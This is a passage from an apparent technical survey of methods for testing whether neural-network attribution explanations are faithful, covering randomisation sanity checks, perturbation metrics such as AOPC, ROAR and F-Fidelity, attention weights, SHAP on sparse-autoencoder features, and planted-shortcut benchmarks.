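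Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the model affects the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their proposed refinements include leaving out features to which the lower layers don't respond and discounting what flows through skip connections, but they concede that such corrections are hard to define and may have to differ between architectures. The 2023 conference version is slightly milder and warns against overinterpreting the test as a primary criterion.

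### Attempts at repair

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two modified versions of the weight test, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, instead of comparing two maps. It does this because a map should be more orderly when the network has learned something.

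Efficient MPRT avoids two of the known problems because it needs neither a similarity measure nor an order for randomising the layers. A method that always returns noise gets no credit, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original. But a rise in complexity doesn't establish that a method is faithful. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduces every fine detail of the photograph when VGG-16 has random weights, and fewer details when it is trained. Its maps might therefore become more complex after randomisation, and it could pass the test for a reason that has little to do with explaining the score.

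*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) changes the method instead. It computes gradient times input for every class and compares the classes at each pixel. The map for a class keeps a positive value only if no other class has a higher one at that pixel, and a negative value only if no other class has a lower one. In a random network, every class is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value. With 1,000 classes, over 99% of the pixels therefore drop out and the map goes almost blank, which easily passes the test.

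The competition between classes makes sense, because a pixel that supports another class even more strongly is poor evidence for the predicted one. But the method passes the test because this filter empties the map when the class scores are random. Passing doesn't by itself show that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the ones that mattered to its prediction.

### Results on text and object detection

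Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the weight test on BERT, a language model they had trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews. They used Integrated Gradients with and without multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. On photographs, the multiplied version kept the outlines of the image after randomisation, and its SSIM was about twice that of the other version. On text, both versions changed immediately, and the typical similarity to the original explanation was close to zero.

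They say the difference comes from how language models represent words. Each word, or part of a word, enters the network as a long list of numbers with no visible structure. The user adds up the attributions over the list to get one number per word, and positive and negative values largely cancel. Attributions for a photograph don't go through this step, so its outlines remain visible after the multiplication.

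The contrast between images and text is also partly due to the measures used. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which depends on signs, for text. When they computed the signed rank correlation for images, it also fell to about zero once the last layer was random, with or without the multiplication, so Integrated Gradients passes for both images and text when the measure is signed.

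Researchers have since applied the procedure to other kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) runs both tests on networks that locate and name objects. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses cascading randomisation to support HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of the picture contributes.

### What passing and failing license

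Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute that a useful explanation method must depend on the model. The disagreement is over what a measured similarity proves.

A high similarity after randomisation is a reason to investigate. The method may ignore the model, but it's also possible that the model kept much of its behaviour, the task has only one thing worth highlighting, the measure discards the signs, or the code has a bug, as once happened with guided backpropagation. A tester can check several of these by comparing the logits before and after, keeping the signs, and trying a task with more than one object. The most informative extra step is probably to use the trained network and explain a different class, because this avoids the problems of random networks. Guided backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP do badly on this test too, and the mathematics explains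 why, so the case against using them to explain a choice between classes doesn't depend on the disputed scores.

People tend to infer much more from a low similarity than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports that HiT's maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but random numbers seeded by the weights would depend on them too. Testing whether the highlighted patches affect the score requires changing those patches.

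## Does the output change when the highlighted features are altered?

A perturbation test changes the features that an explanation highlights and measures how the model's score changes, so it tests causal accuracy. Researchers have developed several formulas for this test, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts them in a common notation. In this notation, s(x) is the score of the input x, usually the probability of the predicted class. Removing a feature means replacing its value with one that represents its absence.

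### Removing pixels in order of importance

The earliest version for heat maps, pixel flipping, worked on images whose pixels had only two possible values. The tester flipped the pixel with the highest attribution, ran the model again, and continued down the ranking. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs. They replaced the highest-ranked square of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, then the next, up to 100 squares or 15.7% of the image. Their summary of the result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

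AOPC = average over images of [1/(L + 1)] × Σ (s(x) − s(xₖ)), with k running from 0 to L

Here xₖ is the image after k replacements and L is the total number of replacements. A good ranking makes the score fall early, which gives a high AOPC.

Samek and colleagues compared three methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three, ahead of deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and the gradient. All five researchers had helped to introduce LRP, though nothing in the AOPC formula favours it. On one dataset of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random ranking. They suggest that the classifier had learned from a different collection of photographs, so its slopes near these images were poorly trained. They also found that AOPC tended to rise as a network's accuracy improved during training. AOPC therefore depends on the model as well as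 the explanation, so a fair comparison of methods has to use the same network.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two similar curves. The deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed, from most to least important, and a small area under it is good. The insertion curve starts from an image with little or no information and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. If pixels are removed in the same way as for the AOPC, the average score along the deletion curve is s(x) minus the AOPC. They used both curves to test their explanation method, also called RISE. The method multiplies the image by many random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which it stayed visible.

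The table applies both curves to the OR network at (1, 1, 1), where removing a feature means setting it to 0.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Average (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Average (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |

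Deletion penalises any order that doesn't put the irrelevant x3 last, while insertion penalises only the orders that put it first. Neither curve depends on the sizes of the attributions, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) can get the same result.

Some researchers trust deletion more than insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few pixels deleted or inserted largely determine the area under either curve. Deletion therefore mostly tests images close to the original, and insertion mostly tests images close to the baseline. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a similar reason, and also reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. Its preference favors its own method, which leads on deletion while RISE leads on insertion, but the argument is still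 reasonable.

Areas from different papers may not be comparable either. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies go through every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

### Removing or keeping a rationale

For a rationale R, a set of features without numbers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) proposed two metrics in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers:

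comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction depended on the rationale. Sufficiency is low if the rationale alone is enough for the prediction, so a low score is better, despite the name. To score an attribution, the tester uses its top few features as the rationale.

For the OR network at (1, 1, 1), the rationale {x1, x2} has the best possible comprehensiveness, 1 − f(0, 0, 1) = 1, and the best possible sufficiency, 1 − f(1, 1, 0) = 0.

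| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| {x1, x2} | 1 | 0 |
| {x1} | 0 | 0 |
| {x3} | 0 | 1 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 1 | 0 |

The rationale {x1} is enough to keep the score at 1, but it isn't necessary, because x2 would also keep it there. The last row shows that a rationale that includes every feature gets perfect values, so rationales can be compared fairly only if they are the same size.

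### Checking the numbers themselves

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treats an attribution φ as a prediction:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over random perturbations I

The perturbation I lists how much to subtract from each feature. The product φ · I is the predicted fall in the score, and the square brackets contain the actual fall. Low infidelity means that the predicted falls are close to the actual ones.

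The result depends on the choice of interventions, as it does with the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. If each perturbation sets one randomly chosen feature of the OR network to 0, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 1/6. If each perturbation sets all three features to 0, the gradient has an infidelity of 1 and Integrated Gradients has an infidelity of 0.

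Faithfulness correlation is less strict. The tester draws random, equal-sized sets of features and replaces each set with baseline values. The metric is the correlation between the fall in the score and the sum of the attributions in the set. With sets of two features, the OR network's score falls by 1 for {x1, x2} and by 0 for the other two pairs. The corresponding Integrated Gradients sums are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the correlation is 1.

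But the attribution (10.5, 10.5, 10) also gets a perfect 1, although it gives the irrelevant x3 almost as much credit as the other features. Adding 10 to each feature's score raises every sum by 20, and a constant shift doesn't change the correlation. Infidelity would penalise this attribution heavily.

### When the altered input is strange

All of these metrics run the model on altered inputs. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing feature or the alteration itself. A photograph with black squares in it, for example, is off-distribution, and the network was not trained to respond to it.

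Suppose the OR network's training data contained only 0s and 1s. Setting x1 to 0 at (1, 1, 1) leaves the score at 1, because x2 is still on. If the tester instead represents absence by −1, the ReLU unit receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the score falls to 0. The comprehensiveness of {x1} rises from 0 to 1 only because the tester used a value that never appeared in the training data.

The opposite error also happens, where the score stays high even though the evidence is gone. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) searched for the smallest set of pixels that kept a classifier's answer the same. They tried four different values for the hidden pixels in a photograph of an ibex. Each time, the search found a set that showed no part of the animal but that the network still classified as "ibex", so the set could get an excellent sufficiency score.

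Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that a classifier may label an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion curve from a blurred photograph, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings, so blurring them barely lowers the score. They describe the aim of deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is different from removing the evidence.

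Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) measured the size of the problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. A network trained on these damaged images still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a network trained and tested on intact ones. A network trained only on intact images did far worse on the damaged ones. Much of its drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information.

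Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise another objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. On inputs unlike the training data, the network's output depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned, so an explanation influenced by these factors is misleading. The paper also compares five ways of removing words from a text and finds that some produce more unusual inputs than others.

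Someone who covers a dog's ear in a photograph with a grey patch wants to know whether the ear mattered to the network's score. A drop in the score can't show this if any grey patch of that size would have caused it. The network's response to grey patches is still a fact about the network, and this is the main defence of interventional Shapley values.

### Retraining on the altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain). It works as follows:

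1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. The share of pixels ranges from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with pixels chosen at random and compare the accuracies.

The new network has been trained on images like the altered ones. If its accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are altered, the heat maps had highlighted information that the network couldn't easily replace.

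On three image datasets, the popular methods gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better on this test than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the heat maps. Suppose the model is again f = x1, x2 always equals x1 in the data, and there is also an irrelevant feature x3. The attribution (1, 0, 0) is exactly right, and setting x1 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. ROAR removes x1 from every example and trains a new network, which can use x2 instead and make no errors. Accuracy doesn't fall, so a correct attribution looks worthless. Retraining has the same effect on the OR network, because a new network can use x2 once x1 is gone.

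ROAR therefore shows whether the remaining data contain enough information to predict the label. Photographs contain a lot of redundant information, as the 64% accuracy with random pixels shows, so a method can do badly on ROAR even if it correctly identifies the pixels that the original network used. The poor results for the gradient and Integrated Gradients are evidence that their rankings don't isolate irreplaceable information, but much weaker evidence that the rankings are unfaithful.

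In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) found a similar trade-off when they trained a network to produce saliency masks. They either left the classifier fixed or kept retraining it on masked images. With their best combination of training objectives, retraining reduced the error in locating objects from 35.7% to 33.4%. But they warn that the resulting maps show what any classifier might use and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one.

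Recursive ROAR addresses the problem of redundant features. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining*. After each removal and retraining, the tester computes new explanations for the retrained model and uses them to choose what to remove next. In the example, a faithful method first ranks x1 highest. The retrained model relies on x2, so the method then ranks x2 highest. Once x2 is also removed, only the irrelevant x3 is left and accuracy drops sharply. A random ranking would remove both x1 and x2 in the first two steps only a third of the time.

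This fixes the redundancy problem, but the test now assesses the method E over a series of models, so it can't show whether E(M, λ) was right about the original M. Madsen, Meade and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to four importance measures on eight text datasets, with two kinds of language model. They found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, which counts against looking for one method that is best everywhere.

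### Making the removal harder to notice

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of ROAR, called information leakage. The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If a heat map outlines a bird exactly, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. Accuracy then stays high, and ROAR gives the heat map a low score because it follows the object so closely. In Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations, the positions of the chosen words could similarly reveal the answer.

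Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and proposed ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal hard to detect. It doesn't retrain the model, which they report reduces computation by up to 99%. They also argue that a good test should rank methods similarly whether it removes the most important or the least important pixels first, and they found that the two rankings agreed better with ROAD.

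Natural-looking replacements can leave some of the evidence in place. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blur for deletion because the classifier could still recover the missing detail, and averaging over neighbours may leave similar clues. The tester has to balance this risk against the risk that a crude replacement will mislead the network.

Chanchal and colleagues' method, ConvAD, hides part of an image without choosing a replacement value. It runs a convolutional network on the original image but sets internal activations to zero wherever they come from the hidden region. They searched for small sets of pixels that preserve the classifier's answer, pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds, and counted how often the classifier still gave that answer. They report that explanations found with ConvAD were on average 30% to 40% better on this measure than those found with other methods.

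ConvAD needs access to the network's internals, and some activations at the edge of the hidden region depend on both hidden and visible pixels. It may also move the off-distribution problem inside the network. Zero is a common value after a ReLU, but the later layers may never have received a large block of zeros beside normal activations.

### Preparing the model for missing features

Another option is to train the model to handle missing features from the start. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with language models in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They masked random words during fine-tuning, the last stage of training on the task, so that texts with missing words were no longer unusual inputs for the model. They did this on 16 datasets, used a statistical test to check that the masked texts were in distribution, and then compared nine importance measures.

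Training the model with masks answers the main objection to ROAR, because the model under test is the one people will use. It also meets the validity condition from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which requires training to cover the altered inputs. But it can't test an existing model that was trained without masks. Someone can fine-tune such a model with masks first, but the fine-tuned model may rely on different features. For example, a network that used only x1 might learn to use x2 as a backup, since x1 would sometimes be missing.

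Zheng and colleagues make this compromise in their method, F-Fidelity. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share β of each input. The same copy is used to test every explanation method, and because no explanation determines which parts are removed, the copy can't learn an explanation's pattern from them. During the test, F-Fidelity removes a random selection of the highlighted features, never more than β of the input, so that the altered inputs resemble those from fine-tuning.

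The F-Fidelity paper compares its test with others on explanations whose correct order is known. It creates these by adding increasing amounts of random noise to explanations from an established method, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's result and the amount of noise when the tester removes the highlighted pixels. A score of −1 is perfect, and +1 means that the test's ranking is exactly backwards. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that removes a random selection without fine-tuning.

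| Dataset and starting method | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In three of the four rows, R-Fidelity was already perfect, so removing only some of the highlighted pixels seems to have mattered more than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where even F-Fidelity was well short of perfect.

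That row may also reveal a problem with the assumed order. Grad-CAM highlights a compact region, and noise scatters the highlighted pixels over the whole image. Removing scattered pixels could change the output more than removing one large region, even if the original map was more faithful. The assumption also requires the starting explanation to be good, which such tests are supposed to establish.

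On film-review sentences, plain removal, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity all recovered the order almost perfectly, so the off-distribution problem doesn't always spoil a comparison. But on sensor readings from a boiler, the tests differed most when the tester kept the highlighted features and removed the rest. The correlations for this version, where +1 is perfect, were 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

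Zheng and colleagues also prove that F-Fidelity can help find the right size for an explanation. They assume that features fall into tiers, with equal importance within each tier, and that the explanation ranks the tiers correctly. Under these assumptions, the metric rises as the tester highlights more features until the top tier is complete, and eventually falls. Real features may not form such neat tiers, but choosing the size is a practical problem that users must solve themselves with most of the other metrics.

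### Attention weights

Perturbation tests can also alter parts inside the network, as they did in a 2019 dispute about whether attention weights explain a language model's predictions. In *Attention Is Not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. They could often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction, so they concluded that the original weights couldn't be the explanation for it.

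Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each input, which doesn't produce a model that training could have found. They trained complete alternative models instead. A simpler classifier did worse with the alternative attention weights than with the original ones, so the original weights did contain useful information about the words. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. The OR network is an example, since x1 and x2 can each account for the score.

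In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested attention weights more directly by setting the largest ones to zero and counting how many they had to remove before the model's decision changed. They often had to remove many, and rankings that used gradients usually changed the decision with fewer removals. Attention weights therefore seem to be a rough guide to what matters, and it would be risky to treat them as an explanation without checking them by intervention.

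### SHAP on the features of a sparse autoencoder

Researchers now apply attribution to internal features as well as words and pixels. Single numbers in the list that represents a token (a word or part of a word) at some layer of a language model rarely have a meaning that a person can name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

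z ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + aₙdₙ

Here z is the model's list of numbers, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the activation of one feature. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which nearly all activations are zero. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. These texts show when the feature is active, but not how it affects the output.

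In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions predict these effects. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the feature activations whether a film review is positive. A linear probe was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network using only 116 selected features was right 74% of the time. They then applied SHAP and other attribution methods to the probes' scores.

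The causal test intervened on the language model itself. Steering adds a fixed amount to one feature's activation, and ablation sets the activation to zero. After each edit, the layer was rebuilt from the edited features and the model continued from there. The test measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful", compared with a run in which the layer was rebuilt from unedited features, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as effects.

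In their main test, they steered all 116 features at the last token. In the table, "importance" is the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the effects, and "direction" is the correlation with signs included. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (identical here) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
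| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP only weakly predicted which features had large effects and did not predict the direction of those effects. The attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the interventions. On the neural-network probe, correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness. Even the weak results were somewhat fragile, because the two significant ones for the neural-network probe disappeared when they steered every token instead of only the last.

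SHAP may not be the only cause of the poor correlation between its attributions and the intervention effects. The attributions explain the probe, but the interventions measure the language model's preference between two words. If the probe uses information that the model doesn't use for this choice, even a perfect explanation of the probe would correlate poorly with the effects.

The other reason is that they averaged signed SHAP values. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP value on one review is its weight times the difference between its activation on that review and its average activation in a background sample. They averaged these values over 2,000 reviews from the same source as the background sample, so the differences almost cancelled and the sign that remained was mostly due to sampling error. A direction correlation near zero was therefore likely from the start, and the probe's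 raw weights, which keep their signs, did much better.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's comparison with explanations of single reviews fits this reading. They ablated features in 100 reviews and considered only the features active in each review. With the linear probe, the direction correlation was 0.14 for the review's own SHAP values and −0.31 for the averaged ones. For importance, the averaged values did at least as well as the review's own, with correlations of 0.29 compared to 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.37 compared to 0.08 for the neural network. As they point out, which explanation does better can depend on whether importance or direction is measured, but the review's own values didn't predict either well.

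They also made 100 sentence pairs for each of two edits whose effects they knew in advance. One edit deleted the only emotional word in a review, and the other added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They checked whether the attributions ranked the features that changed above those that didn't. SHAP did this 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, where chance is 50%. The language model's word preference moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did have an effect.

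Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. This is plausible, but the edits also differ in position. Xie and Al-Moubayed always added the phrase at the end of the sentence, next to the last token, where they read the activations, while the deleted word could be anywhere. Varying the position would show whether it accounts for the difference.

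They also report tests on only 20 randomly chosen features, which they regard as underpowered. In the first set of tests, only one of 22 correlations had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the steering test with ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 individual correlations was significant after correction. With so few features, a real but moderate correlation would usually go undetected, so these results can't show that SHAP is unfaithful. SHAP's importance correlation for the linear probe averaged 0.26 over the ten draws, close to the result for all 116 features, but this isn't independent confirmation because the draws all came from those same features.

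## Do attributions find the features a model is known to use?

Perturbation tests often run a network on inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Some researchers avoid this by adding a feature to the training data, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, so that the network will learn to rely on it. After training, they check that the network uses the watermark and see whether attributions highlight it. The training data includes pictures with and without the watermark, so adding or removing it produces pictures like those the network was trained on.

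A planted feature imitates a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Finding shortcuts is one of the main uses people propose for attributions.

### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when the picture contained no animal. They considered an attribution map ideal if it gave all the importance to the background.

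The 97% shows that the background was enough for the answer, but the animal may have been enough too. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it did well on backgrounds alone, animals alone and both together. This is like the OR network at (1, 1, 1), where an attribution that credits only x1 is wrong. They make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), where the expected attributions assume that a network uses an object correlated with the label, although it could ignore the object and rely on the background.

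Zhou and colleagues' solution is to make everything except the planted feature useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species and give each photograph a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
2. Alter the photographs with the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region, and leave the others unchanged.
3. Train a network and keep it only if its test accuracy is above 95%.

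A network that ignored the alteration would do no better than chance. Its probability of getting 95% of the 200 test photographs right would be below 1 in 10⁴³. Any network that passes must therefore use the alteration.

They then measure how much of the attribution φ falls in the altered region:

share = Σ |φᵢ| over pixels in the region / Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels

The region has to include every pixel that any of the alterations could have changed. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have one at the bottom. A network can recognise a negative photograph by the missing watermark at the top, so a map that highlights the empty top edge may be correct.

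Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of them passed the accuracy check. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently gave a share close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, where a random map would get about 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the answer. SHAP also gave more credit to watermarks that were easier to see, though people need the most help with the ones they can't see.

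However, the measure penalizes noisy maps heavily. Suppose a score is 10 times the watermark's value plus small contributions from 10,000 other pixels, half with a weight of 0.001 and half with a weight of −0.001. In most photographs the small contributions nearly cancel, so the watermark determines the score. But the gradient's absolute values add up to 10 for the watermark and 10 for the other pixels, so the watermark's share is only 50%. This kind of noise may explain some of the methods' shortfall, although the speckled map could still mislead a person looking at it.

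Zhou and colleagues also varied how well the bird predicted the label. If each photograph keeps its original label with probability 0.8, a network that uses only the bird can reach 80% accuracy at best. A network that also uses the alteration can reach 100%, and one that uses neither gets 50%. Treating the bird and the alteration as two players who share the gain in accuracy gives these Shapley values:

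- Alteration: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35
- Bird: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

The alteration should therefore get at least 70% of the credit. The share of credit SHAP gave to watermarks fell as expected when the bird became more informative, but there was no such trend for the other alterations. This target is less well justified than the one with random labels, because it divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, while each map explains one score.

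### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in film reviews and in online comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that never occurred in the original texts and inserted them in three ways:

- Single token: one of two invented tokens gives away the label.
- Token in context: the same tokens give away the label only if another special token is present.
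- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and their order gives away the label.

They added enough of these examples to make each dataset 20% larger. Each network therefore still had to learn from ordinary text as well.

To verify that a network used the shortcut, they inserted the tokens into randomly chosen texts and set the correct label by the tokens alone, which amounts to a randomised experiment. The networks got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while networks trained on the original data got 50%.

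The score is precision, the share of planted tokens that appear at the top of the attribution's ranking. The table gives results for short film reviews. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time.

| Network | Attribution | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
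| LSTM | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT | Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

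The gradient for each token is a list of numbers. "Length" is the square root of the sum of their squares, and "mean" is their average. On BERT, using the length gives the best results in the table, while using the mean gives some of the worst, probably because positive and negative entries cancel in the average.

The plain gradient, which many researchers consider too simple, was the best method for BERT, but it found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. A method could also do well on an easy shortcut and poorly on a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens in long film reviews, but only 0.35 for tokens in context. The results come from one training run per network, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

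Zhou and colleagues used a similar design to test attention weights. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were otherwise random, the network must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. This is possibly because the attention was applied to the output of an LSTM, which mixes each word with its neighbours, so the network could detect the article in "the beer" by attending to "beer". Even so, the low weights would mislead someone who reads attention as importance.

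They also tested networks that select a rationale and predict from it alone. These did almost perfectly when every article was informative. When only the articles in one half of each review were informative, some networks also selected uninformative articles from the other half. A reader would assume those words had affected the prediction.

### Object outlines as an answer key

Many studies score a heat map by how well it matches an outline or box people drew around the object in a photograph. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) criticise this method because a classifier may rely on something other than the object. They cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and others that reported sheep on an empty green hillside.

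Scoring attribution maps against outlines drawn by people measures plausibility, unless someone has verified that the network uses the outlined object. If a network labels a picture "sheep" because of the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and scores badly, while a method that outlines the sheep without using the network scores well. Even always pointing to the centre of the picture scores well, because the object is often there. Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring against human-annotated words for the same reason, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a network may be accurate because it has learned grammatical patterns that no annotator would mark.

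Arras and colleagues instead generate the pictures. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 scenes of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. Each scene comes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the software that draws the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere. The network they explained answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

They use two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object in question. Rank accuracy takes the top-ranked pixels, equal in number to the object's pixels, and counts how many lie on the object. The last column of the table covers only objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

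| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
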